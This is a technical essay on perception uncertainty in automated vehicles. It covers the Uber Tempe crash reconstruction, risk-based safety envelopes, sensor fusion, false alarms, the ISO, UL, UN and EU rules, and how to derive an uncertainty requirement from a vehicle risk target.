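In Tempe, Arizona, the warning signs appeared seconds before the impact. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle belonging to Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had made of her from the vehicle's recorded data:

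| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (LiDAR, as in all later rows) | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between standing still and the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
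| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Each change of class was worse than a wrong label alone because the software then discarded the object's tracking history, and without that history it could not determine that she was moving across the road. It assigned no goal to objects of class "other" and treated them as stationary. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

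The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but avoiding it would have required harder braking than the software was allowed to apply. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it was worried about false alarms. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h). The operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking down until about a second before the crash, while her phone streamed a television show.

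By 4.2 seconds before impact, the software had classified the object as a vehicle, then as unknown, then as a vehicle again. The car was about 80 m from the point of impact and travelling at 20 m/s. Allowing half a second for the system to react, steady braking at 2.9 m/s², less than half the 7 m/s² the software was permitted to use, would have stopped it in time. A planner that slowed the car in response to the unstable classification would have had enough room to stop.

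Uber, however, solved the problem differently, by changing the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes and to brake even when braking could only make a crash less severe. When Uber replayed the sensor data through a later version with these and other changes, the software classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The Tempe crash is therefore good evidence that a vehicle can fail to act on a usable sign of trouble, but weaker evidence that only an uncertainty estimate could have prevented the death. Much of the NTSB's analysis concerns Uber's safety culture and the distracted operator.

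### Safer responses and their limits

Slowing down is usually the least disruptive response to uncertain perception. It gives the sensors time to capture more frames before the car reaches an object, and it shortens the stopping distance. Keeping more distance from the vehicle ahead has much the same effect. Both work best early, while gentle braking is still enough.

An alert helps only if someone is ready to act on it. NHTSA notes that the drivers in the nine Tesla crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. A vehicle without a driver has nobody to alert, so it must choose among the other responses.

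Stopping can be dangerous on a fast road. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* describes two crashes in which Ford cars using driver assistance ran into stationary vehicles at highway speed. A car that stops in a live lane could be hit in the same way. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reported that two fatal US crashes involved Teslas that were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether perception was involved.

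The vehicle therefore usually has a safer response, but which one depends on the road, the traffic behind it and how likely it is that something is wrong.

### Why the choice takes a number

Even a simple warning light needs a numerical threshold, because somebody has to decide when it comes on. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks for the "decision threshold on the confidence value" that triggers each alert. With a single threshold, though, the vehicle responds the same way to every situation past it.

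The cost of the available responses shows why that is too crude. Let *p* be the probability that a weak detection is a real person, *H* the harm of hitting someone, and *B* the cost of braking for nothing. If braking would prevent the collision, it is worthwhile when

$$p\,H > (1-p)\,B, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{B}{B+H}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as braking gently when no one is there, and that braking hard when no one is there, with a lorry close behind, is 100 times as bad as braking gently. While gentle braking is still enough to avoid a collision, the car should slow for anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being a person. Once only hard braking would help, the threshold rises to about 9%. The car should therefore slow early for a detection with a 3% chance of being a person, but not make an emergency stop. The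 planner can make that distinction only if it receives the 3% estimate and that estimate is calibrated. Many systems discard such weak detections before they reach the planner.

A vehicle should also know how uncertain it is about an object's class. Peng and colleagues describe a detector that mistakes a pedestrian for a traffic cone and reports only "cone". The planner may then drive close to the pedestrian at full speed. If the detector instead reported a 45% chance of a pedestrian, the planner could leave room for one. They write that most systems model the risk of hitting other road users but ignore the risk that the perception behind that model is wrong. Their system runs several copies of an image detector, measures how uncertain the combined result is and passes this to the decision-making software. They tested it with real computing hardware connected to simulated traffic.

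### A safety envelope with a margin for uncertainty

A vehicle can use a measure of uncertainty about an object's position directly when it calculates a safe speed. In *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022) start from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for the distances that a car must keep from others, which form an envelope around the car. Ordinary RSS assumes that perception is correct. Bernhard and colleagues enlarge the envelope until the probability that the true envelope is larger falls below a chosen risk threshold.

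A car driving at speed *v* straight towards a stationary object needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/(2*b*) to stop, where *t* is its reaction time and *b* is its braking deceleration. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², this is 7.5 m + 18.75 m = 26.25 m. If the detector reports the object at 30 m and is right, the car can stop with 3.75 m to spare.

Now suppose that the reported distance *d* has a bell-shaped uncertainty with standard deviation *σ*, and that the car may accept a one-in-a-thousand chance that the object is closer than it assumes. One value in a thousand on a bell curve lies more than 3.09 standard deviations below the middle. The speed is then acceptable if

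$$v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2b} \;\le\; d - 3.09\,\sigma$$

With a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the car can count on 28.5 m, which is enough at 15 m/s. With 2 m it can count on only 23.8 m, so it must slow to about 14.2 m/s. The table adds two further cases:

| Standard deviation | Distance the car can count on | Highest acceptable speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 28.5 m | 15.7 m/s |
| 1.2 m | 26.3 m | 15.0 m/s |
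| 2 m | 23.8 m | 14.2 m/s |
| 5 m | 14.6 m | 10.5 m/s |

The car slows more when the estimate is less certain. It need not slow at all if the standard deviation is no more than about 1.2 m, but it must slow by 3 km/h if the standard deviation is 2 m, and to 38 km/h if it is 5 m. The planner repeats the calculation with every frame, and the estimate will often become more certain as the car gets closer.

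A car without an uncertainty estimate could use a fixed margin instead, but to be safe in the worst of these cases, it would have to drive at 10.5 m/s whenever anything appeared 30 m ahead, even on a clear day. Wolf (2024), in *Ensuring Safe Autonomy*, similarly criticizes traditional safety assurance because its conservative assumptions often make vehicles perform poorly. A smaller fixed margin would be unsafe when uncertainty is high. If the planner always assumes a standard deviation of 0.5 m and the true one is 2 m, the chance that the car cannot stop in time at 15 m/s is about 3%, thirty times the intended risk. An overconfident uncertainty estimate would have the same effect.

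The method also assumes that even large errors follow a bell curve. Real detectors occasionally make errors of six standard deviations, which a bell curve practically rules out. The figure of 3.09 is therefore only as reliable as the evidence about rare, large errors. The threshold of one in a thousand has to come from a target for the whole vehicle.

Bernhard and colleagues compared their envelope with several other safety architectures in a simulated highway merge. As intended, the vehicle's balance between safety and progress changed with the chosen risk level and the amount of perception uncertainty. A simulation in which the designers set the uncertainty can show that a planner uses it well, but not that a real detector would estimate it correctly.

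Other proposals follow the same logic. *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Khonji, Dias and Seneviratne, 2019) describes an architecture that combines uncertainty about objects with uncertainty about what drivers and pedestrians intend to do, and limits the resulting risk of collision. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) covers another extension of RSS, in which the confidence of perception sets a lower bound on the probability that an action is safe. If the true scene lies within a stated range with 99.9% probability, and the planner chooses an action that is safe for every scene in that range, the action is safe with at least 99.9% probability.

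### Fleet crash statistics as better evidence

Counting crashes is arguably a simpler way to show that a vehicle is safe than assessing its perception uncertainty. A crash count measures harm directly, includes the effects of missed objects, and doesn't require assuming that errors follow a bell curve. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, can support this argument with its published comparisons, in which its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

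Crash data are much stronger evidence of an existing fleet's overall safety than any calibration test, but a crash count leaves out dangerous driving that happens to hurt nobody. A driverless car that enters a closed work zone and leaves without hitting anyone endangers the workers but adds nothing to the count. The count also doesn't separate perception errors from planning errors, since a car can detect every cone and still choose the wrong path.

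A fleet's average crash rate is a poor guide to safety in rare conditions, and it comes too late for a manufacturer that has not yet put a fleet on the road. Above all, a car cannot use it to decide what to do when it is unsure about an object 30 m ahead. Crash statistics are a better test than uncertainty estimates of whether the whole vehicle is safe, and a manufacturer that has them should use them to check whether its uncertainty estimates and margins had the effect it predicted.

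### Redundant sensors

An uncertainty estimate can only indicate that a sensor lacks information, whereas a second camera, a radar or a LiDAR can supply it. If a camera and a LiDAR each miss one pedestrian in a thousand, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. The Tesla case gives some support to this objection to uncertainty estimates. NHTSA has asked about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. For a car in fog, a radar may well be a better investment than uncertainty estimates for its camera.

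The one-in-a-million figure holds only if the camera and LiDAR fail independently, but heavy spray degrades both at once. If only a tenth of the camera's misses come from conditions that also make the LiDAR miss, both will miss about one pedestrian in 10,000, a hundred times the rate under independence. Unfamiliar objects can also cause both to miss together if developers trained the two networks on the same drives.

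More sensors also produce more disagreements. The car in Tempe had a LiDAR, eight radars and eleven cameras, and it reported no sensor failure during the trip. Its radar first classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, and 0.4 seconds later its LiDAR detected an unknown object. The software resolved such conflicts based on a fixed order of priority and which observation was newer.

The usual alternative is to weight each measurement by its uncertainty. For two distances *d*₁ and *d*₂ with independent errors, the best combined estimate is

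$$\hat d = \frac{d_1/\sigma_1^2 + d_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}$$

Suppose a camera puts an object at 30 m with a standard deviation of 2 m, and a LiDAR puts it at 28 m with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. Weighting each measurement by its inverse variance gives a combined estimate of 28.1 m. If the camera's network understates its standard deviation as 0.2 m, the estimate becomes 29.7 m, and the car assumes it has 1.6 m of extra space that probably does not exist. Redundant sensors make large errors rarer, but a car that combines them in this way needs good uncertainty estimates to benefit from the redundancy.

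### False alarms

Uber suppressed braking for a second in response to a real problem, false alarms. Because dangerous errors are rare, even a good monitor will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that one detection in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, and that a monitor flags 95% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the rest. More than 99% of its alarms are then false. A car that braked hard at each of them would be unpleasant to ride in and might be hit from behind. In a car with a driver, frequent false alerts lead the driver to ignore the true ones.

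The harm from a false alarm depends on how the vehicle responds. Slowing from 15 to 14.2 m/s for a doubtful object is barely noticeable, and such a graded response needs no alarm. Many perception errors also make no difference to the planned path. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) proposes checking whether a possible error matters to the current plan. When a monitor detects a possible failure, the software constructs another plausible version of the scene and compares the plan's risk in the original and alternative scenes. If a parked car may be a van but the plan passes well clear of either, the risk is low and the vehicle carries on. If the alternative scene has a pedestrian in the vehicle's path, the vehicle triggers a safety manoeuvre.

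There is some evidence that needless braking does less harm than developers fear. Uber told the NTSB that false hard braking had not increased after the company stopped suppressing emergency braking, but this is weak evidence because Uber was by then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. On 2 July 2026, NHTSA closed its investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). However, Tesla drivers can override unwanted braking with the accelerator, which passengers in a driverless taxi cannot do.

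The objection does rule out very wide ranges, which would make the car drive very slowly through town. Developers would then be tempted to loosen the threshold until the complaints stop. NHTSA has asked Tesla to list the changes it has made since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and to say whether each one made the system more likely to miss real hazards.

### End-to-end networks

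End-to-end networks may not produce a list of detected objects. As more manufacturers adopt these networks, methods that attach uncertainties to detected objects could become irrelevant to the cars on the road.

An end-to-end network that produces no object list still needs uncertainty estimates, because fog hides the same information from it as from a separate detector. Its designers can have it output several possible paths with a probability for each, and the car can slow down when the paths diverge. Peng and colleagues include the uncertain actions of learned planners among the risks that a vehicle should monitor, although they demonstrate their system only on perception.

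Uncertainty about a path is harder to interpret than uncertainty about a position. If half the human drivers in the training data passed a parked van before an oncoming car arrived and half waited, a well-trained network should give each option a probability of about 50%, even in perfect visibility. The spread then reflects a choice between two reasonable actions rather than doubt about the scene. But if the network misses a pedestrian behind the van, all its paths may agree and still be wrong. Calibration against human driving would show how well the network predicts what drivers do, not whether the path is clear.

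A monitor that works directly on the sensor data avoids part of this problem. In its letter, NHTSA names two such components in Tesla's software, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". The agency has asked for their training data on fog, glare and dust, their thresholds, and their counts of false alarms and missed cases. Such a monitor can report that the view is poor whether or not the driving network produces an object list, but it cannot report that a particular pedestrian may be 2 m closer than expected. To apply the safety envelope to an end-to-end vehicle, the manufacturer would have to run a conventional detector beside the driving network and check each planned path against the objects it detects. That detector would also need its own uncertainty estimate.

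## What standards and regulations ask of perception

The main standards, the new UN rules and the EU's rules for driverless vehicles require the manufacturer to find the conditions in which perception fails, decide how much risk is acceptable and show that the vehicle does not exceed it. They set no numerical limit on perception uncertainty and name no method for estimating it. They also do not require the manufacturer to prove that its uncertainty estimates are accurate, although such estimates make a vehicle safer only if they are.

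The ISO and UL standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer that ignored them would struggle to convince an authority or a court that it had been careful. Regulations are binding where governments apply them.

### ISO 26262: faults

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when an electrical or electronic system malfunctions. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could occur, and how well people could control it. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D. For level D, the most demanding, the standard gives a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours.

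This works for a camera that stops sending images, because a diagnostic program can detect the gap and engineers can estimate how often cameras break. But a network can mistake a pedestrian for a traffic cone even when its weights are intact and the computer multiplies them correctly. A common safeguard against faults is to run the same calculation on two computers and compare the results, which would miss this error because both would produce the same wrong answer.

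The standard also covers systematic faults such as programming mistakes, which engineers find by checking code against a specification. This works for the program that runs the network, but no specification states what each of the network's several million weights should be. The standard does not cover how well a system does its job when nothing has broken, so a manufacturer could meet every hardware target with a detector that misses one pedestrian in ten.

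### ISO 21448: triggering conditions and targets

ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, covers cases where a network runs without a fault but gives a wrong output. Engineers start from a hazard, such as driving into a pedestrian, and look for triggering conditions, which are specific conditions that start a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. Low sun is a triggering condition if it dazzles the camera, the detector then misses the pedestrian and the car drives on. The engineers can improve the system or restrict its ODD, and then test again. They also have to search for unknown hazardous scenarios and argue that few remain.

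The manufacturer sets an acceptance criterion, which is the maximum acceptable risk for the whole vehicle, such as a crash rate no higher than that of careful human drivers. It then derives validation targets from this criterion, such as a number of test hours without a hazardous event. The standard doesn't prescribe values for the criterion or the targets.

It does include a statistical example of how to calculate the amount of testing needed from a tolerable rate of hazardous events. With round numbers, a manufacturer that wants 95% confidence that these events occur less than once in 10,000 hours needs about 30,000 hours of test driving without one. The example assumes a single environment with a constant rate, but real test drives mix environments. If only 1,500 of the 30,000 hours were in heavy rain, the manufacturer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate in rain is below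 about one in 500 hours. The 30,000-hour total would then give a false impression of the car's safety in a wetter country.

Under ISO 21448, a wrong detection is a weakness that engineers have to find and reduce, but the standard does not require the detector to report how likely it is to be wrong.

### ISO/PAS 8800: trained networks

ISO/PAS 8800:2024 extends both standards to AI components. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish with less agreement than a full international standard needs. Developers have to translate safety requirements for the vehicle into requirements on the network, using safety-related properties such as robustness. A network is robust if small changes in its input do not cause large changes in its output.

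The provision most useful for perception uncertainty covers requirements that a network meets for only some of the inputs it may have to process. Developers have to report where such a requirement holds. For example, a detector might place pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position in daylight but not at night. The planner's designers then know that the car must slow down at night or that it needs another sensor. However, the report covers only conditions that someone thought to distinguish. An uncertainty estimate for each detection could help with the others, but the specification lets developers decide whether to use one.

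Test data must also be independent of training data. Developers need to split the data by whole drives, and preferably by place and season, rather than assign frames at random. Two frames recorded a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene, so a network that has memorised one will do well on the other. Data used to tune an uncertainty estimate needs the same separation.

The specification also covers monitoring in operation, because no test set is complete. Calibration is difficult to monitor on the road because there are no ground-truth boxes for the pedestrians a car passes. A manufacturer could label a sample of recordings, or compare each early detection with the more accurate position the car measures once it is closer. If the manufacturer retrains the network in response to the findings, it has to validate the result as a new version, according to a UN document on AI that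 GlobalAutoRegs summarises.

### UL 4600: the contents of a safety case

UL 4600 is a standard from the US safety organisation UL for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It details the topics a safety case must address, including perception and machine learning, and the common mistakes the case must rule out. It does not set an acceptable rate of missed pedestrians or require a particular technology.

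UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds on the road. Suppose a manufacturer claims that 99% of the ranges its vehicle states for pedestrians' positions contain the true position. The indicator would be the percentage that do so in traffic. If it fell to 95%, the claim would be false even if nobody had been hurt, and the manufacturer would have to revise the vehicle or the argument. Claims about perception uncertainty therefore fit well in a UL 4600 safety case, but the manufacturer decides whether to make them.

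### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Manufacturers have to provide:

- a safety management system, the company procedures that govern safety over the whole life of the driving system, with regular audits;
- a safety case;
- results from simulation, test tracks and real roads, with evidence that the simulations are credible;
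- monitoring and reporting of the vehicles in service.

The main duty on perception is very general. Under the January draft, the driving system "shall detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance" of the driving task, as quoted in the law firm Sidley's analysis, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). According to Sidley, the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements and mandates no technology. The last changes before the vote concerned fallback requirements, data recording and editorial points, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, so there is no sign that a perception limit was added late. A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group explained that both texts rely less on strict tests and pass/fail criteria than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring (session report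 reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026)).

The range of relevant objects is still under discussion. In May, the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. The regulation's annexes already describe animals' behaviour, but some experts asked whether the change would require vehicles to respond to insects.

Regulation No. 185 is more specific about the ODD. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes its testing provisions, though the company sells software for meeting them. The safety case must explain how the manufacturer selected scenarios to represent the ODD and its boundaries, and give the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". The tests must include situations that require the vehicle to start a fallback response. Coverage here means how completely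 the tests represent driving conditions, not how often a detector's stated range contains an object's true position. A manufacturer could therefore test under all the conditions in the ODD with a detector whose ranges are far too narrow.

Monitoring in service may not reveal this either. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a study of possible indicators that the European Commission presented to the UN drafting group in October. In a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time to collision with an AUROC of 0.832. These indicators describe how vehicles moved, so they can show that a car follows too closely, but not whether its detector estimated the distance wrongly or its planner set too short a gap.

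The two UN texts differ in legal force. Under the United Nations notice of 30 July, Regulation No. 185 becomes law at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object, and it will not apply in any country that objects. UN News had expected the new rules to enter into force about a month after the vote, which does not fit this procedure. The global technical regulation places no direct duty on manufacturers. NHTSA explains that each country starts its own adoption process and may decline to adopt the regulation if it gives its reasons in writing. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not write the text into its own regulations.

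China says its national rules are based on the UN draft but are more detailed. Its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

A separate guidance document is meant to explain what evidence manufacturers should provide under the UN rules. A draft went before the forum in November 2026, and the forum may adopt it in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026)). Regulation No. 185 could therefore enter into force about two months before authorities agree on how to interpret it.

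### UN Regulation No. 157: a minimum sensor range

UN Regulation No. 157, which is older, is much more concrete about sensors. It covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on motorways and similar roads but may ask the driver to take over. The manufacturer must declare how far ahead the system can detect other road users. This distance must be at least 46 m for a system with a top speed of 60 km/h, rising to 150 m for one with a top speed of 130 km/h.

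These figures correspond roughly to stopping distances. A car travelling at 60 km/h that starts braking at 4 m/s² after half a second stops in 43 m. Because no system achieves its full range in all conditions, the regulation requires the system to detect conditions that shorten the range and compensate for them, for example by driving more slowly or handing control back to the driver. Ice or dirt on a sensor shortens the range as fog does, so the system also needs to detect blockages. The regulation also provides that a single perception error not caused by a fault should not lead to a hazard.

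The regulation sets a minimum detection range but no required probability of detection at that range, so it does not limit uncertainty. A detector that misses one pedestrian in twenty at 46 m has a 77% chance of detecting the pedestrian in all five of five test runs. The regulation also does not require an estimate of how far a detected pedestrian may be from the reported position.

### EU Regulation 2022/1426: the edge of the ODD

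EU law relies on Regulation No. 157 for automated vehicles that still need a driver. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles, and is directly binding in all member states. Its definition of operational safety explicitly covers hazards from false and missed detections, and from fog, rain, shadows and sunlight.

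Under the regulation, the driving system "shall be able to anticipate exits from the ODD". It has to recognise rain, snow, fog, light intensity, time of day, lane markings and the type of road. When it reaches the boundary of the ODD, it must stop the vehicle in the safest possible place, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². Stopping from 80 km/h at that rate takes 62 m, so a car that notices a fog bank only once it is inside will cover much of that distance with poor perception. Manufacturers set the boundary themselves, so one might end its ODD at 200 m of visibility and another at 100 m. The regulation does not specify how reliably either vehicle has to recognise its limit.

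The regulation contains figures for avoiding collisions, and these limit perception errors indirectly. When a pedestrian or another vehicle enters the car's path, the car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than

$$\frac{v}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where *v* is the relative speed, *β* is the braking deceleration, *ρ* is the time to start braking and *τ* is the time to reach full braking. For a vehicle with belted passengers, the regulation assumes 6 m/s², 0.1 s and 0.3 s, which gives 1.41 s at 50 km/h. The car has to manage this in any weather, provided that the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 s beforehand.

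At that limit, the car stops just short of the pedestrian. If its detector needs one extra frame of 0.1 s, the car travels another 1.4 m before braking and hits the pedestrian at about 15 km/h. The rule therefore leaves little room for late detection. But it applies to defined scenarios, and a car that passes them on a test track may still fail in one case in a thousand on the road.

The manufacturer must set its own acceptance criteria for the risk of the whole vehicle. A footnote in the regulation suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours, but allows other measures. The regulation does not convert this figure into a limit for a detector. The manufacturer's application has an entry for "uncertainty of the results", but this refers to the validation results, not to the perception system's outputs while driving.

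The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for automated parking at up to 30 km/h. The manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. This is circular, because a manufacturer whose system cannot detect a crawling child could specify a larger object. Two other provisions limit this problem. The vehicle must avoid all collisions with road users in its path, and the approval authority, not the manufacturer, sets the pass/fail criteria.

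### US guidance

The United States has no federal regulation specifically for automated driving systems. NHTSA is consulting on new voluntary guidance from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2027, and may extend the consultation. GlobalAutoRegs lists the possible chapters, including safety cases, system capabilities, testing, work zones and monitoring after deployment. None is specifically about perception, though the chapters on capabilities and testing could cover it. NHTSA plans to publish drafts chapter by chapter, so American manufacturers will have no new federal guidance on perception for some time. The agency can still investigate defects, as it is doing with Tesla, but these investigations usually begin after something has gone wrong.

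### What the manufacturer has to decide

Each document contains figures for something other than perception uncertainty, or no performance figures at all:

| Document | Legal status in December 2026 | Figures for performance |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | voluntary | hardware failure rates |
| ISO 21448 | voluntary | example calculations only |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | voluntary; not a full standard | none required |
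| UL 4600 | voluntary | none required |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | takes effect only through national law | none in the January draft |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | may enter into force in late January 2027 | manufacturer's own targets for ODD coverage |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | binding where countries apply it | sensor range of 46 to 150 m |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | binding in the EU | time limits for avoiding collisions; suggested 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour |
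| US guidance | voluntary; not yet written | – |

A manufacturer that wants to rely on uncertainty estimates therefore has to build that part of the safety case itself. It must decide whether the claim concerns an object's existence, class or position. It must also decide how often the estimate may be wrong, justify that error rate from the acceptance criterion for the whole vehicle, and choose which groups to check separately.

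A manufacturer could also leave out uncertainty estimates, and none of these documents would prevent that. If its vehicles drive slowly, keep wide fixed margins and use several kinds of sensor, it may be able to show that their risk is acceptable without the estimates.

### Outcome-based rules

Rules of this kind are outcome-based, meaning they require a vehicle to be free of unreasonable risk but let the manufacturer decide how to achieve this. This approach suits perception because a single limit on errors would be too strict for some vehicles and too lax for others. A camera that works alone needs smaller errors than one backed up by radar, and a car that parks itself at walking pace can tolerate errors that would be deadly on a motorway.

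A legal limit on D-ECE would also invite manipulation, because a manufacturer could meet it by discarding low-confidence detections, including those of real pedestrians. Regulators cannot keep up with the methods either. The UN's global text took about ten years to complete, and any technique the drafters had named at the start would probably be out of date by now.

Suppose one manufacturer shows that its 90% ranges are reliable and another does the same for 99.9% ranges. Both claims may be true, but the authority judging them has no agreed basis for deciding whether 90% is enough. Each manufacturer also supplies the data and can choose the measure on which its detector does best. The problem goes beyond perception. In September, the UK pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching provision for assessing them (GlobalAutoRegs). Japan has raised a related concern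 about end-to-end systems, whose decisions are hard to inspect, reproduce and trace after an accident.

The Netherlands has proposed an "AI management system" to close the gap between AI and such open rules. Manufacturers would have to follow set procedures for data, model development, validation and monitoring, and authorities would not need special AI tests. Sound procedures make a bad detector less likely, but an auditor who checks only the procedures will not discover that the detector's uncertainty ranges are too narrow.

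Requiring manufacturers to disclose their own targets would be more useful. Under Regulation No. 185, manufacturers already choose their own metric and target for ODD coverage and must document both. A similar rule for perception would require manufacturers to state which uncertainties the vehicle estimates, how accurate the estimates must be in each important condition, and how they performed on independent data. Authorities could then compare manufacturers without imposing a single limit. The UN's group on AI could draw on a paper about evaluating the uncertainty of object detectors, which China submitted in March 2026 along with the work on SOTIF entropy by Peng and colleagues (GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*).

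## Deriving a requirement on perception uncertainty from a vehicle risk target

After setting an acceptance criterion for the whole vehicle, a manufacturer must turn it into a number that engineers can test on a detector and its uncertainty estimate. ISO 21448 suggests this step for the higher levels of automation, but Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) write that the standard "stays vague" about the method. Their paper, *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describes the safety framework behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road.

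### From a hazard to a limit

The derivation starts with a hazard, meaning a traffic situation combined with a dangerous reaction by the car. The manufacturer assigns that hazard a share of the risk that the acceptance criterion allows for the whole vehicle. The manufacturer then uses this share to work out how often the car may react wrongly, which is the performance target, and how much of that target depends on the uncertainty estimate.

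For situations that arise suddenly and pass quickly, Werling and colleagues multiply four quantities:

$$\text{injuries per hour} = \text{situations per hour} \times P(\text{wrong reaction}) \times P(\text{collision}) \times P(\text{injury})$$

In one of their examples, which uses simplified numbers, the car ahead steers around a vehicle stopped partly in the lane. This happens once in 50 hours, an automated car that fails to react always crashes, and one crash in ten is fatal. If the manufacturer allows one death in a billion hours from this hazard, the automated car may fail to react in only one such situation in two million. No single detector is that reliable, so the example uses a camera, a radar and a LiDAR, and the car brakes if any two of them signal a need to brake.

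Some hazards need no performance target because the risk is acceptable without any reaction from the car. For example, Werling and colleagues estimate that trees falling between the car and the vehicle ahead would cause about six severe injuries in ten billion hours even if the car never reacted, and they accept that risk.

### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative. The hazard is that the car drives too close to a pedestrian because the detector misplaced the pedestrian's bounding box. The manufacturer allows 10⁻⁷ harmful events an hour from this cause, or one in ten million hours.

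A critical encounter is one in which a pedestrian is so close to the car's path that a misplaced box could lead to a collision. Suppose that there are 0.1 critical encounters an hour. When a misplaced box goes unnoticed, other safeguards, such as a second sensor or emergency braking, fail to prevent a dangerous approach with a probability of 0.01. A dangerous approach harms someone with a probability of 0.1. If *u* is the share of encounters with an unflagged error, then

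$$0.1 \times u \times 0.01 \times 0.1 \le 10^{-7}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u \le 0.001$$

Unflagged errors may therefore occur in at most one encounter in 1,000. Tests show that the detector misplaces the box by more than 50 cm in 1% of encounters, which is ten times too often. The uncertainty estimate has to make up the difference. If it flags a share *f* of these errors, then

$$0.01 \times (1 - f) \le 0.001, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f \ge 0.9$$

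The uncertainty estimate must flag at least 90% of the errors. This fraction is the earlier measure P(uncertain|inaccurate), counted per encounter instead of per box. A manufacturer could also meet the target by cutting the detector's error rate to a tenth, and the vehicle would then need no uncertainty estimate for this hazard.

The calculation assumes that the car is safe once the estimate flags an error. If the planner's response to a flag fails in 5% of cases, the estimate has to flag about 95% of errors instead of 90%. The requirement also needs a limit on false alarms.

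### When errors and safeguard failures coincide

The figure of 0.01 for the other safeguards is the weakest in the example. It may be correct as an average over all encounters, but the calculation needs the probability that the safeguards fail *when the detector has made an unflagged error*. Heavy spray can cause both. The required flagging rate rises quickly with this probability:

| Probability that the safeguards fail, given an unflagged error | Share of errors that the estimate must flag |
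|---|---|
| 0.001 | none |
| 0.01 | 90% |
| 0.05 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 99% |
| 1 | 99.9% |

Suppose that 5% of encounters take place in heavy spray, where the detector misplaces the box 10% of the time and the safeguards fail 10% of the time. In all other encounters, both rates are about 0.5%. Both still average about 1% overall, as in the worked example, but the two failures coincide about five times as often as they would if independent. With 90% of errors flagged, the car causes about 5 × 10⁻⁷ harmful events an hour, five times the limit.

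The result is worse if the estimate also does badly in spray. Half of all errors occur in spray, so an estimate that flags 80% of those errors and every error elsewhere still flags 90% overall. That estimate would pass the original test, but the rate of harm would be 10⁻⁶ an hour, ten times the limit.

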